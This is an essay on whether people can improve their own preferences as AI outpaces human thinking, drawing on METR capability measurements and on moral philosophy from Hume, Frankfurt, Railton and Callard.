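# Can humans improve their own preferences when they cannot keep pace with AI computation?

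## The question and the terms it uses

Improving a preference means coming to want something better, which is different from getting more of what one already wants. People's preferences sometimes improve, as when they lose the taste for cigarettes, outgrow a grudge, or stop wanting to win every argument. How far anyone can do this on purpose is an old question in moral philosophy, and fast-improving AI has made it more pressing. As machines take over more of the thinking, results will depend less on how well people think and more on what they ask for. Some writers therefore advise people to stop competing with machines on speed and range of thought, and to get better at knowing what to want. The advice rests on the factual claim that people cannot keep pace with machines and the less familiar claim that people's preferences can get better, not just change.

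### How fast machines are pulling ahead

The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives an AI system the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needed. The system's "50% time horizon" is the human task time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. This measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long the system takes. METR notes in its results tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

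Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with more tasks, for a total of 228. The doubling time over the whole period was the same, but it was much shorter in recent years, at 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. In the new results, the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of three and a half minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had one of 320 minutes.

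METR acknowledges that these numbers are rough. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values are approximate. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Since May 2026 the tracker has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The doublings also differ in difficulty. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going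 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the more recent gains were harder to achieve.

A newer figure comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the growth rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall estimate as a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times, and adds METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. METR also thought that AI's help with its own development explained most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Outsiders cannot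 check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks that all such measures mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had released on real research work by their own staff. On that work, AI systems reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam adjusted the figure upward) and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from test scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the material, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times quicker. Even a factor of ten leaves a good deal of the gap unexplained. So the claim that people cannot keep pace is well supported for tidy tasks with checkable answers, but much less so for the untidy work that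 fills most jobs.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who heads the AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. The same article reports a consensus, even among worried researchers, that the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. By early December the discussion had turned to what people would do with a vastly capable AI that served them faithfully. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that many people rejected a *handoff*, in which AI systems have the final say on most high-stakes decisions, while admitting that strong forces would push towards one. Anyone who refuses a handoff still has to decide what to aim for, and so has a reason to want to do it well.

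### Capacity and preference

*Capacity* is how much, how fast and how well an agent can compute, regardless of what it wants. A *preference* is a person's or group's ranking of one option over another. An agent can have more capacity without having better preferences, or any at all. A pocket calculator does long division better than its owner but has no preferences. Someone who thinks slowly may still want good things, and thinking quickly makes a person with cruel preferences more dangerous. So a machine's greater capacity does not by itself make human preferences worse, or make the machine's preferences, if it has any, worth adopting.

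METR's tests measure capacity in this sense. The tasks are self-contained and well-specified, and a program can score the result, so someone decided what would count as success before the AI system began. In November 2026 METR extended the tests to longer and more open-ended work, which is closer to open judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

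One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a new line of research. Models can also lag in understanding what a person wants. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes an OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, and METR's results describe the models of a single autumn, so neither is a reason to expect the weakness to last.

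Capacity and preference are distinct, but more capacity can change what a person prefers. A villager who votes for a dam without realising that it will flood her street would vote differently if she could work out the consequences, but only because she already cares about her street. Someone who worked out every consequence and cared about none of them would still have no preference.

### Preferences, values and moral judgements

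Suppose a diner named Ana eats factory-farmed meat most evenings. She enjoys it but wishes she didn't want it. She usually chooses between chicken and lentils, and she can afford and cook either.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how AI researchers model people, points out that a preference is formally just an ordering of two options. That ordering may represent a disposition to choose one option over the other, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. For many choices the difference hardly matters. But if Ana chooses chicken for dinner and likes it more than lentils, yet thinks on reflection that the lentils would be better, she prefers chicken in the first two senses and lentils in the third.

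The standard mathematical model goes by choice. It assumes that the probability that a person picks an option $c$ rises with the option's expected utility $U$, a number for how much the person wants it:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks what she wants most. When $\beta$ is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows her choices approach perfect consistency. Suppose Ana has chicken on nine evenings out of ten and lentils on the tenth. The odds of 9 to 1 then give $\beta(U_{\text{chicken}} - U_{\text{lentils}}) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. The model treats the tenth evening, when she finally ate what she thought she should, as noise. An assistant that relied only on her past orders would keep ordering chicken. Researchers have extended the model to cover what people say as well as what they do. This would let Ana's testimony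 count, but only as another ranking, without her reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences leave out the reasons behind them. They call "preference" a thin concept because it contains only the idea that one option is better than another. Values such as honesty, health, beauty and helpfulness are thick concepts, because each describes something as well as praising it. To judge an act helpful, for example, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought it closer. A *value* is a lasting concern from which people construct many preferences as occasions arise. In their model, the options are first ranked separately under each value, then the person trades the rankings off against each other as far as she can, and then she decides. For Ana, chicken ranks first on taste and last on concern for animals, and after a long day she tends to choose by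 taste.

People may also be unable to trade one value off against another. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may rank neither option above the other and yet not consider them equal, and a single utility number for each option cannot express that.

This thinness is useful because an economist can infer preferences from purchases without asking for reasons, and a compact utility function is far easier to work with than a full account of what someone cares about. But preferences are less useful when new options appear. Suppose Ana's brother Ben also thinks lentils are the better dinner, but for the sake of his heart. If both are offered meat grown from cells, with no slaughter and the same fat as ordinary meat, their values help predict what each will think of it, but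 their shared ranking doesn't.

The distinction also separates bringing a preference into line with an existing value from acquiring a new value. Ana already cares about animals, but her dinner preference doesn't reflect it. A man who feels nothing for animals would need a new value before his preferences could move in the same direction, which is more to ask of him and harder to justify.

A *moral judgement* is a verdict that an act or state of affairs is right, wrong, better or worse, such as Ana's view that factory farming is wrong. Many preferences, like preferring tea to coffee, involve no moral judgement. A person can also make a moral judgement and still choose against it, as Ana does most evenings.

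### Wanting to want something else

Ana's wish not to want meat is a *second-order desire*, a desire about her own desires, rather than a preference between dinners or a verdict about farming. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea central to the theory of free will in a 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a summary by the philosopher Ted Sider, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a person's will as whichever desire succeeds in producing action. A person who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition.

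Frankfurt's main illustration is a pair of drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to abstain. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain, while the other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire he acts on. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, she acts on a will other than the one she wants, which is what Frankfurt means by lacking freedom of the will. Frankfurt adds that a wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants. But the wanton has no concern with whether his desires are worth having, and greater capacity would not give him that concern.

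Ana resembles the unwilling addict, though her craving is weaker and nothing stops her from ordering the lentils tonight. Her case is closer to an example in Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, in which someone wants a chocolate chip cookie and wishes he did not. Ana could succeed in two ways. She could keep craving chicken but eat lentils, so that the desire she endorses becomes her will, or she could lose the craving. Only losing the craving gives her exactly what she wished for, and she cannot do that on the spot through willpower.

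Frankfurt allowed that a person's second-order volitions need not express any moral stance. Ana might, out of vanity, want to lose her taste for meat. A debt collector might wish he felt less pity because it slows him down. Whether a change that satisfies a second-order desire is an *improvement*, meaning a change that meets some stated standard, depends on the standard.

### Who should do the improving

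Writers on the subject give three main answers. The first is that people should refine their own wants. The computer scientist David Bau takes this view in *The Art of Wanting* (2026), where he predicts that wanting well will become the main human work. The second is that machines should work out what people would want if they were better informed and thought better, and should act on that. The third is that people first need more time, and should put off irreversible decisions until they have done much more thinking.

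Machine help with reflection falls between the first two. An AI system might show Ana how farms raise the chickens she eats, present the best arguments on either side, and ask why she wants what she wants, but leave the judgment to her. Where this falls between the two depends on how she uses the help. She refines her own preferences if she comes to understand the reasons, but the system does the refining if she adopts its conclusion because the system reached it.

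## What makes one preference better than another

To improve Ana's preferences, she or a machine acting for her needs a way to tell a better preference from a merely different one. The main standards philosophers have proposed are coherence, information, endorsement, origin and correctness. All of them face an old objection that people's deepest desires are not open to rational criticism.

### Hume's argument

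In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason cannot oppose passion, contrary to the common view that the two fight and reason ought to win. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". We use reasoning to find out how things are connected, such as which causes have which effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what he owes, but the total moves him only because he wants to pay his debts. Someone who cared about neither a cause nor its effect would not be moved by learning that they are connected. Hume argued that only an impulse can oppose another impulse, and since reason produces none, it cannot hold back a desire either.

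Hume's second argument was that a passion cannot be false because it represents nothing. A belief is false when it fails to match what it represents, but a man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his height does. In Hume's most famous example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no mistake of reasoning.

Hume's view still allows criticism when a desire rests on a false belief, or when a person chooses means that will not achieve what he wants. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when a friend convinces him that it isn't. (Strictly, Hume says that even then the belief is unreasonable, not the desire.) Summaries of Hume tend to miss how much this allows. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, says Hume's followers hold that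 knowledge should not change desires. A reader corrected it with the example of a drinker who wants what is in his glass until he learns that it is petrol, not gin. Hume denies only that reason can criticise an ultimate desire, one that a person has for its own sake. People want most things for the sake of something else, so a good deal of improvement is possible on his terms.

Hume also explained why people think otherwise. Some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On this view, when Ana's concern for animals conflicts with her appetite for chicken, a calm passion is competing with a more intense one. Hume called the habit of letting calm passions win "strength of mind", and he thought nobody had it all the time.

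### Coherence

Preferences are coherent when they fit together without conflict. The best-known argument that they ought to is the money pump. Suppose Carla prefers a holiday in Athens to one in Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens:

$$A \succ B \succ C \succ A$$

Carla holds a ticket to Athens. A travel agent offers to swap it for Cairo if she adds $1, and she accepts. For another $1 he swaps Cairo for Berlin, and for a third dollar he swaps Berlin for Athens. She now has the ticket she started with and is $3 poorer, and the agent can offer the same trades again.

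Circular preferences like these can arise innocently. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

Gustafsson thinks the standard money pump is unconvincing, because a person who knows all the offers in advance can reason backwards. Carla can foresee that if she swaps Cairo for Berlin, she will then pay to swap Berlin for Athens. She would end up with Athens and less money, and she prefers Cairo to that. She therefore stops after the first swap. She hasn't been exploited, because she has paid $1 for a ticket she likes better than her old one.

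Carla still loses money under a different sequence of offers. The agent announces three offers in advance and stops as soon as she accepts one. First, she can pay $1 to keep Athens. If she refuses, he will offer to swap Athens for Berlin, and if she refuses that, to swap Athens for Cairo. If she turns down all three, she keeps Athens for free. Carla knows that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers Cairo to Athens. The second offer is therefore a choice between Berlin and Cairo, and she would take Berlin. That makes the first offer a choice between Athens less $1 and Berlin, so she pays the dollar. She has reasoned ahead correctly and still paid for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson extends the sequence until the loss passes a million dollars.

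Gustafsson defends other requirements in the same way, including completeness, which means that of any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone violates completeness because they cannot rank poverty in a democracy against comfort without freedom. Gustafsson would count this as a defect, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard it as a reasonable response to values that cannot be traded off against each other.

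Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes a long-standing objection that people can avoid exploitation without fixing the preferences that expose them to it. Carla, for example, could stay away from travel agents. Gustafsson replies that he is criticizing the structure of her preferences, whatever she does to protect herself.

The more serious problem is that coherence rules out few preferences. Carla can break her circle at any of three points, and the money pump gives her no reason to choose one over another. Terrible preferences can also be consistent. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a very powerful machine whose goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Because people's desires are incoherent and conflict with one another, the easiest way to do this might be to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the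 ground. Their preferences would then be coherent, but hardly anyone today would call the change an improvement.

### Information

By the information standard, a preference gets better as it approaches the person's *idealised preference*, what she would want with fuller information and better thinking. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, which he described as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical study, the process aims to undo peculiar associations formed in childhood. A man who has hated dogs since one bit him when he was four might lose the aversion by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. The study objects that this separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational ones from irrational ones.

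Railton (1986) gives another version in *Moral Realism*. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who has all the facts about his body and circumstances and reasons faultlessly. The test is what this informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids. The test isn't what the informed Lonnie wants for himself, because the two are in different positions. For example, the actual Lonnie badly needs more information, which the informed one has no use for.

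Preferences can improve this way without anyone working out which preference is better. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) explains that on Railton's account, Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he is ill abroad.

Railton is defining what is good *for* a person, and he does not claim that informed people would want what is morally right. He accepts that some people, because of their makeup, may have informed selves who would want things the rest of us find repulsive. He also leaves open how definite an informed self's wants would be.

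The main objection is about why information should have this authority. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a version by the philosopher David Enoch. People charge the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's good depends only on her desires, Enoch sees no reason to correct those desires first. Anyone who wants to correct them seems to believe already in a right answer that doesn't depend on them.

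Sobel replies that people desire particular options, and information gives them an accurate idea of what those options are like. A taster who cleans her palate between ice creams is trying to find out which one she likes, and nobody has fixed the answer in advance. This reply works well for ice cream and for Lonnie's milk, but it is less convincing when the information would change the person. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. Full information might turn him into a music lover. But if the actual David feels nothing for music, it is hard to see why what he would want after that change gives him a reason to go now. Information most plausibly improves a preference when it serves something the person already cares about, as it would if Ana learned more about how farms keep chickens.

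### Endorsement

By the endorsement standard, a preference improves when it comes to match what the person wants to want. Ana wishes she did not want meat, so her preferences would improve if she stopped wanting it. The standard is attractive because she sets it herself, so no expert has to tell her what is good for her. It also reflects something people think is important about being a person. According to the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, Frankfurt held that to count as a person, someone must have some view about which of their desires should move them to act.

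The usual objection is a regress. Ana's wish is also a desire, and it may be no better than the craving. Perhaps it comes only from vanity, and she wishes she were less vain. If a second-order desire needs the support of a third-order one, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end. If it needs no support, it isn't clear why it should outrank the craving. Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the series by committing decisively to one of her desires, but people also commit decisively to bad ones. Sobel mentions the philosopher Michael Smith's related point that Hume's followers have no reason to side with a second-order desire over whichever desire is stronger.

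Another weakness is that a person can reach agreement with herself by changing either a desire or her attitude toward it. Ana could lose her craving for chicken, or she could keep it and stop minding it.

### Origin

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which narrow to match what a person can get without her choosing or noticing the change. Under an origin standard, a preference is better if it formed in a good way, such as through experience or reflection, and worse if it formed through pressure or a lack of alternatives.

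The history of a preference matters most for people with few options. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she does not want to. Her preferences may be consistent, she may know what a school is like, and she may be content with her preferences. The only reason to doubt her preference would then be how she came to have it.

Elster did not object to what he called character planning, in which someone who knows she cannot have a thing deliberately tries to stop wanting it. The adjustments to circumstances that he did object to can end in the same preference, but in character planning the person decides on the change.

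Every preference has a history that the person did not entirely choose. Ana may care about animals because she grew up with a dog. If an unchosen origin were enough to discredit a preference, it would discredit all of them, so the standard needs a rule for telling bad origins from harmless ones. That rule is hard to write without relying on a view about which preferences are good. An injured dancer who slowly comes to love teaching has adapted to the options she had left, much as the fox did, yet most people would be glad for her.

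### Correctness

The last standard is that a preference improves when it moves closer to what is actually right or good. If factory farming is wrong, then a person who goes from not caring about it to opposing it now has better preferences, whatever anyone thinks of the change.

The standard depends on there being moral facts. Railton believes that there are, that they consist of natural facts, and that people can investigate them much as they investigate the rest of the world. He also thinks present moralities could be wrong in quite general ways. Muehlhauser and Helm list rival views, including that morality is a systematic error and that moral statements assert nothing. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

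Even if there are moral facts, people have not agreed on how to find them. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with a genie that will enforce, throughout the universe and forever, whatever consistent moral principles a person gives it. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single pleasant experience. Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that every moral theory so far proposed would lead to an outcome nobody wanted. But people who recoil from the genie's universe are relying on a moral judgement they trust more than the theory. The story is therefore better evidence that existing theories are unfinished than that there are no moral facts.

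Oxford University Press' essay raises a different worry, that minds far more capable than ours might discover the correct values and that human beings might not matter by those values. Correct preferences could therefore be uncomfortable for the people who adopt them.

### The standards applied to Ana

Suppose Ana starts working evening shifts at a place whose canteen serves no meat. After a year she has lost her taste for chicken and orders lentils even in restaurants. She has learned nothing new about farming and did not take the job for the food, but she is pleased with the change in her tastes.

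| Standard | Is Ana's new taste an improvement? | Can a follower of Hume accept the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No verdict. Two dinners cannot form a circle | Yes, as advice to someone who minds the losses |
| Information | Probably. An informed Ana who cares about animals would want her to want lentils | Yes |
| Endorsement | Yes. She has lost a craving that she wished to lose | Yes, but a second-order desire has no special authority |
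| Origin | Doubtful. The canteen removed the chicken and her taste followed | Only where the change rests on a false belief |
| Correctness | Yes, if factory farming is wrong | Not as something reason can demand |

Endorsement and origin conflict most sharply. Ana got exactly what she wished for, but by a process much like the fox's. If she had taken the job because of the canteen, the doubt about origin would disappear, even though her taste, knowledge and satisfaction would be the same.

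The standards also give different results in a second case. Suppose the canteen serves chicken every night, and after a year Ana no longer cares about the animals. Her desires no longer conflict, so her preferences pass the test of endorsement. But if factory farming is wrong, they have become worse. An observer who checked only whether she was at peace with what she ate would report success in both cases. The
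 result also depends on when the observer asks, because a year earlier Ana would have been dismayed by the change.

A taste as such cannot be correct or incorrect. *Gastronomic Realism*, an essay on whether there are facts about good food, treats it as an ordinary psychological fact that some foods taste better to some people than to others. Ana made no error in liking chicken, and her change of taste matters morally only because of what happens to the chickens.

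A follower of Hume can accept the information standard most easily, since it extends Hume's example of the fruit. Coherence is harder to accept, because Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good, and he would probably have said the same of Carla's circular preferences. But if Carla wants to keep her money, a follower of Hume could point out that she is wasting it. He could also correct the fox's belief that the grapes are sour, though not if the fox had lost his appetite for grapes without forming a false belief.

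A follower of Hume can believe in moral facts, and so can say that some preferences are morally worse than others. Railton agrees with Hume that reasons for acting depend on a person's ends, and borrows his example of a knave who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" He has judged correctly and reasoned well, but he has no reason to change unless he cares about justice. A follower of Hume therefore cannot expect to argue him out of his preferences, though experience, habit or a new attachment might still change what he cares about.

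### When people change their moral answers

These standards assume that there is a settled preference to assess. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how settled people's moral choices are. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Each description covered eight features, such as the years of life the patient would gain, the number of children who depended on them, their time on the waiting list and any past violent crimes. The researchers invited participants to five sessions of 60 pairs each, about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that participants would not recognise them.

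Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they went against their own more usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly divided. People who weighed more features were less consistent, and those who took longer to answer were also modestly less consistent. Carelessness alone would not produce that pattern, and longer thought did not reliably lead people to a stable answer.

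Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person's weighting of the features changed over time. Each person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Roughly half of the participants were in groups that came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts. The researchers concluded that choices alone cannot separate a genuine change of mind from fatigue or wandering attention, and they recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

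There are more basic reasons not to treat a changed answer as an improvement. Someone who picks patient A, then B, then A again cannot have improved both times. The descriptions contained the same facts each time, so participants who switched were not responding to new information about the patients. Most participants also left no record of whether they preferred their later answers on reflection, because only those who completed all five sessions had to describe how they decided.

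The figures also give a rough idea of how much change to expect when nothing has happened. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, then two answers to the same question will differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is about 11% when $p$ is 0.06 and 32% when $p$ is 0.2. So if researchers ask a hard moral question once before teaching and once after it, up to about a third of the answers might change even if the teaching had no effect. They therefore need a comparison group that received no teaching. The real figure will vary, since some people are much steadier than others. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a week or two, and lasting values may be far more stable than choices between strangers in a survey.

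### A test for improvement

An experiment cannot measure whether preferences are correct without first assuming the answer to the moral question, and coherence is too easy to achieve to be strong evidence of improvement. The other standards and the kidney study suggest four questions to ask of any claim that someone's preferences have improved. A change could pass on all four and still make the preferences morally worse, but a change that fails on any of them needs some other justification.

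- Did the change last? Researchers should ask again after weeks or months, and compare the answers with those of people who went through nothing.
- Was the person informed? They should have known the facts that bear on the choice, including what they would be giving up.
- Do they endorse it? It helps to know what they thought of such a change beforehand as well as afterwards. Earlier dismay doesn't prove that a change is bad, since a bigot might dread becoming tolerant, but it is a reason to look harder at how the change came about.
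- Could they have resisted it? They should have been able to notice the influence and refuse it, and should have had real alternatives. Otherwise the change may be a case of *steering*, which means moving a person's values or judgements in a direction the person did not choose, whether or not anyone intended it. Ana could have cooked chicken on her nights off, and the fox had no way to reach the grapes.

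## The view that people must do the refining themselves

Suppose a machine could change Ana's preferences in a lasting way that she endorsed. Some writers think this would still be the wrong arrangement, because people have to work out for themselves what matters. Bau argues that only people have the authority to decide this. The philosophers Agnes Callard and Ruth Chang describe parts of the work that a person apparently cannot delegate.

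### Wanting as a skill

Bau compares office work today with weaving in the early 1800s. Weaving patterned cloth took two people, a skilled weaver and a boy who raised and lowered the threads by hand. The Jacquard loom, which followed punched cards, put the boy out of work, and within a few decades steam-powered looms had replaced the weaver too. But the idea of writing instructions for a machine eventually created work for millions of programmers. Bau expects AI to take over most intellectual labour in a similar way, which is why he predicts that the new work will be wanting things.

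Bau thinks that to want something well, a person first has to understand what the choice will lead to. A four-year-old who eats a whole bag of candy wants the taste and not the stomach ache. AI can trace consequences that nobody would find unaided, but Bau thinks the person choosing has to know them too. She then has to specify what she wants. A traveller who asks for the cheapest way from Boston to Los Angeles by tomorrow, and says he doesn't need a comfortable seat, has not ruled out being cut up and sent by overnight parcel. Finally, she has to recognise whether she got what she had in mind. When Bau writes software with AI, he finds he can manage roughly twenty times the complexity for the same effort. At that scale he cannot understand or specify everything in advance, so he has to notice what went wrong and start the cycle again.

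Much of this helps people get what they already want, and a follower of Hume could accept all of it. But going through the cycle can also change a preference. Suppose Ana tells an assistant to order her healthy dinners without meat. After two weeks of salads, she realises she had liked the chicken mostly because it was hot. She couldn't have told the assistant that at the start because she didn't know it.

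### Authority and stakes

Bau argues that even if machines became better than people at the skill of wanting, they would still lack the authority to decide what matters. He compares AI to a houseplant, which grows towards the sun and so, in a loose sense, wants light. Nobody consults the plant about city planning, because its wants are not the kind that count, regardless of how well it identifies goals. He thinks the same will be true of AI however capable it becomes. People have "skin in the game", because they suffer and flourish, they die, and their children inherit whatever they leave behind.

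Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, answered, "buddy _i_ am a plant growing towards the sun". He recalled that many early sceptics of language models had described rich mental processes that he didn't find in himself. He suspected that Bau was doing the same with wanting, and that something much simpler could produce the same behaviour. Bau replied that he wasn't relying on any special inner experience. He argued that responsibility comes from having something to lose, and that Jones has to live with the consequences of his choices however his wanting feels. Bau added that any skill feels structureless until people learn to see how it works, and that schools could teach wanting as they came to teach reading and statistics.

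This deals with Jones's objection, but it makes the argument depend entirely on stakes. In March 2026 a reader commented that a developer could easily give an AI agent something to lose by connecting it to a bank account. An agent that sold its services to pay for its own servers, and shut down when the money ran out, would have a goal and could fail. The same is true of a thermostat with a dying battery, but few people would say that anything bad happens to the thermostat. Bau's test is whether the agent itself can be harmed, and having a bank balance doesn't show whether it can. If some future AI system could suffer, his test would seem to give its wants some weight, and he would have to give up the claim that AI will always be like the plant.

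Even then, it wouldn't follow that the system should decide for Ana. Having something at stake gives a being a claim to have its interests counted, but not necessarily a right to decide. The chickens have more at stake in Ana's dinner than she does, and they have no say in it. Judges do have a right to decide, but they must step aside from cases in which they have a personal stake. Their authority comes from a public that set up the courts and has to live with the results.

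The example of judges also shows a gap in Bau's argument. People who have the authority to decide can usually delegate it, and they might knowingly delegate some decisions to AI. Bau makes a good case that the decision belongs to people in the first place, but to show that they shouldn't delegate it, he needs to say what they would lose by doing so.

### Learning to value something new

*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, by the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017), suggests one answer, although it is about university education. Callard distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Her mother values opera, so she might travel to the Bayreuth festival at great expense. Callard merely believes that opera is valuable, and people who know her would be mystified if she made the trip. To value opera, a person has to believe it is good, respond to it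 emotionally, see it as a reason to do things, and feel that these responses are warranted.

Suppose Leo finds most classical music dull. Once or twice a slow movement has caught his attention, and friends he trusts love this music, so he suspects he is missing something and signs up for a course. His reason is puzzling. If he already valued the music, he would have no new value to acquire, but if he doesn't, it is hard to see why he should give up his evenings for it. He might want to impress his friends, but then he would be serving a value he already has.

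Callard calls what Leo is doing *aspiration*. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains that an aspirant starts with only a partial idea of a value and works both to acquire it and to understand it better. Callard's essay *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces a kind of reason for such efforts. Someone with a *proleptic*, or forward-looking, reason knows that his appreciation is defective and acts to improve it. Leo may not be able to say what is good about a string quartet, but he can tell that he hears less in it than his friends do.

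Callard had the same experience when she began a doctorate in classics. If asked what she hoped to get from it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages and wrote Greek prose in the style of Plato before she began to see the subject's value. She came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and responsible for keeping the texts available to others.

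She contrasts this with *self-cultivation*, in which a person changes herself for the sake of a value she already has. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because refusing their food conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. She also tried to learn to enjoy the meat. Ana's wish to lose her taste for chicken is self-cultivation too, whereas someone who felt nothing for animals would have to aspire to care about them.

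In *Aspiration*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that people acquire new values in this way. He says that someone who avoids mushrooms, then tries them and likes them, has only discovered a taste he would have had all along. Callard replies that one could say the same of a student who learns geometry, who always had the potential to understand the theorem but still had to learn it. She thinks that people can learn to value things too, and that "trying to like" a piece of music is an activity in which the listener attends to what is good in it and doesn't just wait to see whether he enjoys it.

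If Hanson is right, an AI system with data on thousands of similar listeners might be able to tell Leo which composers he will come to love. That would save him time, but like Callard with opera, he would believe the music is valuable without valuing it, and he would still have to do the listening. Someone who delegates the choice of what to care about may end up with correct beliefs about what is valuable and not care about any of it, a loss that Bau's argument from authority doesn't cover.

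Callard's account is less help in deciding which values to acquire, because she says she is assuming the changes she discusses are for the better. A recruit to a violent gang might also glimpse something admirable in its code and work hard to make that code his own. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book on aspiration, objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. Many people do take up music because they enjoyed some and want more, which ordinary desire explains well enough, but they still have to learn to hear it for themselves.

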